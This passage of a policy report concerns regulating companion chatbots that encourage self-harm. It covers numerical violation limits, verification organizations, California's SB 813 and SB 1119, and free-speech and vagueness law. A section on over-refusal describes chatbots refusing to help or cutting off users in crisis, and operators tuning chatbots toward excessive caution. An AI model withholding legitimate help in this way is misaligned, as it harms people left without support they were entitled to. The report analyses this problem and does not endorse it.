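| Competent human | Unknown until someone measures how people do |
| Lowest practicable rate | Depends on whether the operator could afford a better safeguard |

An absolute rate is the easiest to understand and enforce, but someone has to justify the number. The EU's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles, for example, give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The absolute number therefore came from a comparison with human drivers, for whom governments have decades of records, but no such records exist for conversations about self-harm.

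By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to prove directly that it met the EU figure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than three years. Chatbot operators, by contrast, can generate 30,000 conversations quickly and without putting anyone in danger.

AILuminate mostly grades chatbots against a reference. The reference combines the two best-scoring "accessible" models by taking the worse of their two scores. Accessible models are relatively open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The last column below assumes that the reference violates the standard in 2 percent of its responses.

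| Grade | Violation rate required | With a reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

If a chatbot is graded against reference models, the regulator doesn't have to decide what is safe in absolute terms. Grader error also matters less, because the same evaluator judges both systems and makes similar mistakes about each. The standard rises as the reference models improve, so a chatbot can drop a grade without getting worse. But if every available model is unsafe, an unsafe chatbot can still earn a "Good". MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean that a model is safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several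 leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use, but that all the models tested were less safe when people tried to get around their safeguards.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

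For chatbots, it is less obvious who the careful and competent human would be. A well-meaning friend might agree that things are hopeless, while a trained crisis-line volunteer would be much less likely to. The volunteer is the better comparison for a product that people use as a confidant. A regulator could ask volunteers to respond to the same simulated users as the chatbot, and have graders judge both without knowing which was which. However, if volunteers rarely fail, as one would hope, researchers would need tens of thousands of their conversations to estimate the failure rate.

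Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable" requires operators to do more as safeguards improve, but it doesn't give testers a number to check against. The Health and Safety Executive therefore combines the duty with fixed limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a risk of death imposed on the public by an activity is generally intolerable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between those figures, the organisation responsible must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

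The same structure would suit chatbots. The regulator could run its own test on the best available systems, set a maximum rate that those systems can meet, and publish it as a fixed number so that operators know what to aim for. Operators below that rate would still have to adopt affordable improvements, and the regulator would lower the maximum on a published schedule.

### Why over-refusal needs its own limit

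AILuminate counts only violating responses, so a chatbot that refused to talk about self-harm at all would earn an "Excellent". An operator under pressure to lower its chatbot's violation rate might therefore make the chatbot steadily more cautious. The invented figures below show what could happen in 100,000 conversations.

| Setting | Conversations that encourage self-harm | Conversations that withhold appropriate help |
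|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Moderate | 10 | 6,000 |
| Very cautious | 1 | 40,000 |

The moderate setting just meets the limit of one in 10,000. The very cautious setting would prevent nine more cases of encouragement but withhold help in another 34,000 conversations. If the law also barred operators from withholding appropriate help in more than 10 percent of conversations, only the moderate setting would meet both limits.

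Chatbots have shown this kind of caution. In the 2025 study involving RAND, ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe research by Judd and colleagues, who found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk.

Users may have no other source of help. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some avoid crisis lines because they fear being taken to hospital against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation effectively abandons someone in crisis, which may itself be harmful. Displaying a crisis number and ending the chat may not be adequate support by clinical standards.

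Nobody has good figures for how many people such refusals harm. The most direct evidence comes from users' accounts. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people whom Replika had harmed may have stopped using it and so missed the survey. Still, if even a few of the 30 were right, a rule that stopped such chatbots from responding would cause some deaths as well as prevent others.

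Over-refusal is easier to measure than encouragement because it is more common. With a true rate of 6 percent, 2,000 independent conversations would give an estimate accurate to within about one percentage point. The test should concentrate on people who ask for help or raise self-harm for harmless reasons. OpenAI sensibly checked whether its new safety notes made ChatGPT worse in everyday chats, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. But excessive caution is more likely to appear when a student asks about suicide statistics or a user wants to talk about an old injury.

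### The objection that a limit permits harm

Any limit above zero seems to permit companies to harm some of their users. A legislature that published a limit of one in 10,000 would accept that a service as large as ChatGPT might encourage 135 people a week to self-harm, none of whom would have agreed to that risk.

A limit of zero, however, would ban every current chatbot, including those that help far more people than they harm. A law without a number, such as California's SB 1119, leaves each operator to choose a limit, and the public may never learn what it is. Once a government publishes a limit, voters can object to it and a later legislature can lower it.

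An operator that meets the limit can still be held responsible for individual cases. In US vehicle law, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law. A chatbot law could similarly use the limit to decide whether a product may stay on the market and still let families sue. It could also require operators to correct any failure they can reproduce. If a particular kind of role-play reliably led the chatbot to encourage self-harm, the operator would have to correct that failure even if the overall rate was well below the limit.

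The objection is more persuasive against a single average. Suppose teenagers in role-play account for 2 percent of conversations about self-harm, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in one in 250 of their conversations and one in 49,000 of everyone else's. It would barely meet an overall limit of one in 10,000, although the teenagers faced 40 times that rate. A separate limit for each group would reveal the higher rate, but each group would need its own 30,000 conversations with no encouragement of self-harm. A regulator could do this for only a few groups, and should start with children.

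## Who checks: audits and independent verification organizations

Suppose 50 operators each release four versions of a chatbot a year, under a limit of one violation in 10,000 conversations. Checking them all would take 200 tests of about 30,000 conversations each, or six million conversations a year. If an AI grader wrongly flags 1 percent of these, experts have to read 60,000 conversations, which takes 5,000 hours at five minutes each. A state agency could hire the three or so clinicians needed, but it would struggle more to hire engineers to keep the tests up to date, because AI companies pay them far more than governments do. The operators already have engineers, but the operators would be judging their own products. Several proposals would therefore give the work to private bodies that the government licenses and supervises.

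### From regulatory markets to independent verification

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments create a market for regulation. A government would set the outcomes, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators would compete for clients, but the government would regulate them directly, whereas under self-regulation an industry chooses its own goals. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the paper first appeared in December 2019, and later joined Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

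Hadfield and Clark revised the paper in 2023 and published a journal version in 2026. In it, they argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn legal goals into tests, while industry standards bodies make value choices that elected governments should make. Under their scheme, the government would make the value choices and private regulators would develop the technology for checking compliance. A private regulator of banks, for example, could require its clients to let software sample their transactions automatically. A private regulator of chatbots could sample conversations the same way all year round. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in such tools but do not think the model will work everywhere.

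The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers of the most capable models could seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection makes more sense when a customer uses a model to commit fraud than when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, since the teenager has not misused anything.

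Fathom's independent verification organizations (IVOs) combine parts of both proposals. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and voluntary for harm to individuals and property. A company whose product passed could advertise that. According to Fathom's *Approach*, the company would also gain "legal certainty", as either a rebuttable presumption that it complied with the law or evidence to use in court.

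Fathom sponsored California's bill on independent verification organizations and has had an interest in its outcome. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), records that Fathom named itself as one of the few bodies likely to qualify as a verifier. Fathom is a nonprofit and says it accepts no corporate donations.

### Six steps, applied to self-harm

Fathom considers a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm a clear use case for independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *IVOs in Action*, its essay on self-harm and teenage suicide, the government sets the outcome and independent experts handle the technical side of regulation. Fathom later rehearsed the process with Transluce, the nonprofit that tests chatbots with simulated users. *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes the rehearsal, a day of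 role-play for specialists in fields such as machine learning, tort law and mental health. One of the two cases they discussed was the generation of material encouraging self-harm.

For a companion chatbot, the scheme could work as follows (the details are invented):

1. The legislature sets the objective. Chatbots must not encourage self-harm, and a regulator sets the limit at one in 10,000 conversations.
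2. An organisation with clinicians and engineers applies for a licence. It has to show that its methods can detect chatbots that exceed the limit.
3. The organisation devises its test criteria, including the simulated users, the instructions for graders and the number of conversations.
4. It tests the finished product and gives a verdict, which applies only until the operator makes a substantial change.
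5. If the chatbot passes, the operator gains a legal benefit. For example, a court might presume that it took due care unless an injured user's family produced evidence to the contrary.
6. A chatbot that stops meeting the standard loses its certificate. A verifier that misses serious failures, or loses its independence, loses its licence.

Verifiers would have the most freedom in the third step. One might rely on simulated users and another on samples of real conversations. If they reached opposite verdicts on the same chatbot, the regulator would learn that at least one method was faulty, which it might never discover with only its own test. But an operator that could choose between them would probably hire the one more likely to pass its chatbot.

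### How California's SB 813 changed

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would originally have put most of these steps into law. Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria for choosing verifiers | The bill itself, for the attorney general to apply | A new state commission | The Government Operations Agency |
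| What verifiers assess | Whether developers take "heightened care" and follow best practices | Whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" | The risks a system poses, using metrics the verifier identifies |
| Who sets the standard for AI systems | Each verifier, in a plan that ensures "acceptable mitigation of risk" | The commission | No state body |
| Legal benefit | A defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | None until July, when a committee added the wording that became law | The audit is relevant in court but not conclusive |

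The legal defence in the first version drew the most criticism. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that if a certified companion chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, the defence would have restricted a victim's family from suing. It would also have protected any company that used the certified system, even one that had noticed a danger and ignored it. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that a family could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption would still have put a burden on families, because the operator holds most of the evidence.

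The June 2026 version was closer to outcome-based regulation. A seven-person commission would have written a minimum standard and an advanced one. Under the advanced standard, verifiers would have considered whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and how severe and likely the harm was. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This objection was reasonable for a commission covering all of AI, but it would have been much weaker for one covering only chatbots and self-harm.

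Legislators removed the commission and both standards from the final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards, but nobody is assigned to decide what results an AI system should achieve.

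The first of the six steps is therefore missing. A verifier could take its objective from another law, such as the duty in SB 1119 to take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm. But SB 1119 doesn't set a maximum violation rate either, so one verifier could certify chatbots that fail in one conversation in 1,000 while another allowed only one in 100,000.

The sixth step is also weaker than in the 2025 version, which would have let the attorney general revoke a verifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The final law requires the agency to consider factors such as conflicts of interest, misleading applications and cybersecurity lapses. Certifying a product that causes significant harm isn't on the list, though it might count as conduct that "calls into question" the verifier's competence.

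Companies don't have to use a verifier, and the law gives them little legal reason to. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, and the final wording mostly confirms this. It also makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant without mentioning the result, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give an audit that the chatbot failed.

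On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which CIO Dive reported creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In November he released a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the roadmap as reflecting many of Fathom's recommendations.

### Other states and Congress

Virginia acted first, in April 2026, with SB 384, which orders only a study of the IVO model. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products meet them. According to Fathom, companies that take part will gain "a trusted market signal". The pilot is closer to Hadfield and Clark's division of labour than California's law is, and it could include self-harm if the state chose that as one of its outcomes. Ohio legislators have proposed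 their own scheme. The trade group TechNet has warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice across states.

The proposals in Congress concern the most powerful models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft, which has no legal force, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verifiers and would require large developers to hire one to check their compliance and risk controls twice a year. A verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

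The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, goes further. Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The Great American AI Act draft wouldn't help enforce the goal of not encouraging self-harm, because its verifiers would look for catastrophic risks. Even a companion chatbot that encouraged hundreds of teenagers to self-harm could fall outside the scheme.

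### Auditing a process and verifying a result

California's SB 1119 requires independent audits of companion chatbot operators every two years from 2029, to check whether they adopted the required policies and followed them. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July 2026 required an audit every year. Legislators had previously removed audit requirements from SB 243 and AB 1064, and as of that July, no California law had required independent audits of AI.

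An audit of this kind checks whether an operator followed its own policy. Suppose the policy is to filter every reply and review a sample of conversations each month. One operator follows this policy, but its chatbot still encourages self-harm in one conversation in 1,000. It passes the audit, although its chatbot fails ten times as often as a limit of one in 10,000 would allow. A second operator skips two reviews, but its chatbot encourages self-harm in only one conversation in 50,000. This operator fails the audit, even though its users are much safer.

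Legislators may still prefer process audits, because an auditor can settle most questions by reading records and interviewing staff. Accountants have long done this kind of work, whereas few people have tested chatbots for encouragement of self-harm. Illinois's legislature chose process audits for powerful models in SB 315, which it passed in May 2026. The bill would have auditors report whether a large developer had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls.

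Process audits can also reveal problems that a test would miss. An auditor might find that the operator ran a safety test 20 times and reported only the best result, or that managers knew about a dangerous kind of role-play and did nothing. Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests, but the company's internal records contained evidence that it had cheated.

Fathom compares its model to an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork. SB 813 allows both. It defines an audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems", but requires the agency to consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation". A Californian verifier may therefore measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, but the law does not require it to.

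The two checks are most useful on different schedules. An operator that releases four versions a year will release eight between SB 1119 audits. A verifier should test the results of each major version, which it can do within days. A slower audit every year or two could examine whether the operator reported its own tests honestly.

### What a verifier needs to see

Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a rigorous audit of a leading AI company requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

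Some developers accept much of this in principle. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would give evaluators access to the company's unredacted risk report and most capable models, along with reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish what they found. OpenAI has stressed that a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it. Fathom compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

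To check whether an app encourages self-harm, a verifier would need the finished app, real conversations that it selected itself, the results of all the operator's own tests, and notice of each substantial update, including changes by the model's developer. It could do without some of a frontier laboratory's secrets. A small operator that rents its model may not know when the developer has changed something, so its contract would have to require the developer to tell it. SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access to what they would need, so they will see only what their clients agree to show them. An operator that refuses to share real conversations can look for a verifier that doesn't ask for them.

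### Lenient verifiers and paying clients

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which verifiers compete for business by lowering their standards. New Zealand's private building certifiers were a weak point in a similar system. Clark and Hadfield themselves discuss two other warnings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, US regulators had let Boeing's own employees carry out many of the safety checks. Clark and Hadfield draw more hopeful lessons from the private certification of medical devices and the regulation of lawyers in the UK.

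Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report on a February 2026 workshop, argues instead that competition between verifiers will produce better tests. Current tests leave much room for improvement, since typical evaluations still use only a handful of prompts.

Competition would have that effect if the customers wanted accurate verdicts. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils might want them, and so might an insurer that would have to pay for injuries. But the verifier is hired by the operator, which mainly wants to pass. A parent who sees two seals of approval can't easily tell which verifier was stricter. The optimistic prediction therefore depends on somebody else checking the verifiers.

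SB 813 lets verifiers charge their clients market rates but forbids making any payment depend on the result. This doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since a verifier that fails a chatbot this year may lose the contract next year. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

There is good evidence that such changes can work. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some of the private auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.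 These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A government could apply all three changes to chatbot verifiers, although a judgment about a conversation is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading.

### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, found that rewarding a verifier for each unsafe company it catches is likely to fail. They built a model using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as people copy the ones that succeed. In the model, AI companies race to develop a product and can go faster by neglecting safety. Private regulators choose between careful checking, which costs them money, and lax checking, which detects nothing. The companies can see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how safely to behave.

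The interesting case is when companies behave safely only if the regulator is careful. Suppose careful checking costs a regulator one unit per company, and the government offers a payment of two units (an invented figure). The table shows the regulator's profit.

| When the government pays | Lax regulator, so the company is unsafe | Careful regulator, so the company is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company | 0 | −1 |
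| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 0 | +1 |

Under the first scheme, which the paper calls a bounty, a careful regulator deters unsafe behaviour so well that it has nobody to catch. It therefore loses money and has no reason to stay careful. Under the second scheme, "vigilant incentives", the government pays the regulator for keeping companies' behaviour safe, even when it finds nothing wrong.

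The second scheme works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed. In the example, a lax regulator earns nothing because the government always finds out. If the government found out only 40 percent of the time, the lax regulator would keep its two units in the other 60 percent of cases and earn 1.2 on average, more than the careful regulator's profit of one. In general, the payment must exceed the cost of careful checking divided by the chance of discovery. A state that retested one in five certified chatbots and always recognised a bad one would have to pay verifiers more than five times the cost of careful work, or threaten them with a further penalty, such as losing their licence.

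Bova and colleagues also found that overly generous incentive payments can lead to overregulation, which slows companies down even where the risks are low. They still concluded that, under uncertainty, regulatory markets balance safety and speed much better than direct government regulation.

This is a theoretical result about a race to build advanced AI, and nobody has tested it on companion chatbots. It may not carry over fully, for example because real operators may not know how careful a verifier is. But the reasoning about bounties applies to any checker that works by deterrence. California has adopted neither scheme, and its verifiers will instead earn their money from clients. The state could move towards the second scheme by collecting fees from operators, holding part of each fee for a year, and then paying it to the verifier unless a retest showed that the verifier had missed a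 serious failure.

### Objectives too vague to license against

A government can't tell a good verifier from a bad one unless it knows what the verifier should find. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce asked what objective criteria could replace phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute, which wanted stricter regulation, similarly argued that legislators should define such terms clearly before delegating decisions to private bodies. It also noted that the attorney general apparently had to designate at least one verifier, even if no applicant was good enough.

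Fathom's supporters can reply that the terms were vague because the bill covered all of AI, and that verifiers would make them specific. But if each verifier decides how much risk is acceptable, the public loses control of the decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to keep.

If the objective is narrow, the regulator could set applicants an exam. It could prepare ten chatbots whose violation rates experts had already measured, including some that failed only late in long conversations, and ask each applicant to test them without knowing the answers. An applicant that approved a chatbot with a violation rate of one in 1,000 would not get a licence. The regulator could repeat the exam each year with new chatbots. This would work for encouragement of self-harm once the legislature had defined it and set a limit, but not for an objective such as "safe for children", because nobody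 could determine the correct answers.

### Whether operators will volunteer

Good verifiers are of little use if operators don't hire them. Participants in Fathom's February 2026 workshop said industry demand for independent checks was still weak and investors were hesitant. At a panel the same month, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of Fathom said verification could give companies clearer liability, access to insurance, and an advantage with buyers such as school superintendents. Another panellist, the Japanese legal scholar Hiroki Hibuka, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments could create one by requiring verification in their own contracts.

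These incentives are strongest for large companies that sell to schools, hospitals and governments. A companion app that sells subscriptions directly to lonely users has no institutional buyer to persuade, and may have no insurance. Nomi and Chub AI, which told Australia's regulator that they had no dedicated safety staff, are unlikely to volunteer early. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to certify operators that were already careful.

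This is a good reason to make verification compulsory for chatbots that children use, as Hadfield and Clark originally proposed. Fathom would require it only for catastrophic risks, but its main argument for compulsion, that the stakes are too high to leave participation optional, also applies to a child in crisis. The cost could seriously burden small operators, so a state might pay for their first test or let apps built on the same model share part of the work, though each app would still need its own test.

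## Enforcement in court: fair notice, free speech and causation

When an operator breaks the law and won't put things right, somebody has to take it to court. A public prosecutor can seek penalties and an injured user's family can seek compensation, but they have to prove different things.

In an invented case, Maya, who is 15, has used a companion chatbot for three weeks. One evening she writes that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot doesn't show a crisis line number, and several of its replies seem to accept her plan. She injures herself that night, and her parents find the conversation. One law requires operators to show a crisis number whenever a user expresses a wish to self-harm, and another forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm.

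| | Rule requiring a crisis number | Rule against encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| What a prosecutor must prove | Maya expressed a wish to self-harm and no number appeared | The replies, read in context, encouraged her |
| Main evidence | The chat log | The chat log and the opinions of expert graders |
| Likely defence | Her message was too unclear to trigger the rule | The replies were only sympathetic, the rule is too vague, or it violates free speech |
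| What her family must also prove | The number would have prevented the injury | The injury would not have happened without the replies |

Anyone can see from the log that the number is missing. Encouragement is a matter of judgement, so each side would hire clinicians to interpret the replies. A good operational definition would narrow the dispute, perhaps to whether one reply agreed with Maya's plan or only with her feelings.

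If the law set a limit of one violation in 10,000 conversations, Maya's conversation alone could not show that the operator had exceeded it. A prosecutor would need test results or a sample of other conversations. Her family would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, because one failure might be within the limit.

The log can also be lost. From July 2027, according to GovBuddy's copy of SB 1119, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

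### Fair notice

US courts can strike down a law for vagueness, because the Constitution requires fair notice of what is illegal. A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it encourages officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter when a law affects speech, since people who are unsure what it prohibits may also avoid lawful speech.

Part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, has so far failed this test. The Act bars online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept this provision on hold, along with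 a ban on manipulative design that used the same phrase.

California had offered clear examples of material detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges answered that the difficult cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the Act gave no guidance on those. Because the Act referred to "a child", a business with millions of young users might be liable if any one reacted badly. The words "reason to know" did not make the Act clearer, since a business can know all the facts and still not know whether they amount to material detriment.

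The ruling is preliminary, and the case now returns to the district court, according to *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The judges lifted the rest of the injunction, mainly because NetChoice had not shown how the Act would apply to the full range of businesses it covers. The vagueness ruling may still have wide effects, because other states' design codes use the same terms (Marmor, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, 2026).

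A ban on encouraging self-harm is much narrower than a ban on everything detrimental to a child, so it should be easier to defend. A ban on "material encouragement" would bring back "material", one of the words that made the broader ban hard to defend.

HB 18, a Texas law, is closer to the chatbot laws. It requires social media companies to have a strategy for keeping known minors away from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. In August 2024 a federal district court blocked this requirement because it held that the requirement was vague, violated free speech, and conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. On vagueness, the judge asked when an extreme diet becomes an eating disorder.

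In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the block in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), relying only on Section 230. It did not decide whether the wording was vague or violated free speech. One of the three judges, James Ho, would have let Texas enforce the whole law. He argued that the law required only reasonable steps, and that a platform's selection of posts is its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

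Another part of the decision suggests how judges might read the Texas wording. A student group and a man who posts about his bipolar disorder feared that platforms would filter out their posts. The Fifth Circuit held that they had not shown this was likely, and observed that the man's posts plainly offered helpful advice. It gave little weight to a YouTube executive's statement that the company might have to hide from minors everything that mentioned self-harm. Chatbot operators could similarly predict over-refusal, but they would need better evidence, such as test results.

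New York's chatbot law uses nearly the same verbs as HB 18. The appeals court did not decide whether those verbs are vague, so operators can still argue that they are. A policy analyst quoted by Levy also thinks several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

Section 230 will probably help chatbot operators less than it helped the platforms in Texas, because no other user wrote the chatbot's reply. OpenAI has still relied on it in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*.

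Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees the Californian rulings as guidance for legislators. She advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the design code. Several drafting choices would help to answer the objection about notice, and SB 1119 already makes some of them:

- The law can describe what a response does, such as urging self-harm or agreeing with a plan, instead of its effect on whoever reads it.
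- Where effects matter, the law can refer to an ordinary child. SB 1119 counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child".
- It can borrow a definition that professionals already use. SB 1119 defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines".
- It can say what remains lawful. SB 1119 expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

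A numerical limit would also help, because an operator would not face a penalty for misjudging a single reply. But the operator would still have to know which replies to count, so the law would also need a clear definition. The regulator could defend its definition with data on how often independent graders agree. If they nearly always did, a company would find it hard to argue that ordinary people had to guess what the law meant.

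### When encouragement is protected speech

A clear law can still violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Two state courts have considered how far the First Amendment protects speech that encourages a suicide.

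In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed a law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide. The defendant, a nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves, and two did. The court agreed that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life, but it struck out "advises" and "encourages" because those words could cover people who merely expressed support for suicide and had little connection to any death. It upheld the ban on assisting, which it interpreted as providing what a person needs to carry out a suicide, through actions or words. A trial judge later convicted the defendant of assisting one of the two suicides.

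Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors there charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter. At 17, she had used text messages and phone calls to press her boyfriend to kill himself, and when he abandoned an attempt, she told him to go back to it. The state's highest court upheld her conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). It held that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were integral to the crime of recklessly putting pressure on a vulnerable person until it overcame his will and caused his death. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

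If courts applied these cases to chatbots, a ban on giving practical help would be the easiest to defend. A ban on pressuring a particular user would be the next easiest, although Carter's conviction depended on proof that the pressure caused a death, which a rule about outputs would not require. A ban on presenting self-harm as admirable would be the hardest to defend, because that resembles the "encouraging" that Minnesota could not prohibit. A legislature should put these bans in separate clauses, so that a court can strike out one and keep the others.

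A law that covers only children is narrower than Minnesota's and so more likely to survive a court challenge, but it could still be struck down. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, despite the state's argument that the ban protected them.

### Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech

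Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. The main early ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used the companion app Character.AI. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. She let most of the suit proceed and wrote that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

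Operators have two good arguments. The first is that people have a right to receive information, and a user who asks a chatbot about the history of suicide loses information if the state censors the answer. The second is that developers choose what their models should and should not write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated similar choices by social media companies about which posts to show as expression.

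On the other side, nobody at the company chose the words Maya read or meant to tell her anything. The developer would probably say the reply was the opposite of what it intended. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result in *Moody*, suggested that a platform's decisions might lose protection if the company handed them to an AI system. A family can also base its claim on the product's design, such as a failure to respond to obvious signs of a crisis, rather than on any idea the chatbot expressed.

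Users' right to receive speech seems the more persuasive ground for protecting chatbot output. The argument is strong for information and discussion, but much weaker for pressure on a distressed child, who did not ask for it. A narrow ban on such pressure could therefore survive even if courts decide that chatbot output is generally protected.

A legislature can't avoid the First Amendment simply by regulating methods. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a different part of California's design code, which required businesses to assess and mitigate the risk that children would see harmful material. It reasoned that the requirement made businesses give opinions about content. SB 1119 also requires risk assessments, but of an operator's own chatbot rather than other people's posts.

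Companies challenge required notices too. In November 2026 NetChoice sued New York over a law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. The association's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), objects that the state is forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces". A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A rule requiring a crisis line number should be easier to defend, because courts are more lenient when a law requires factual, uncontroversial information.

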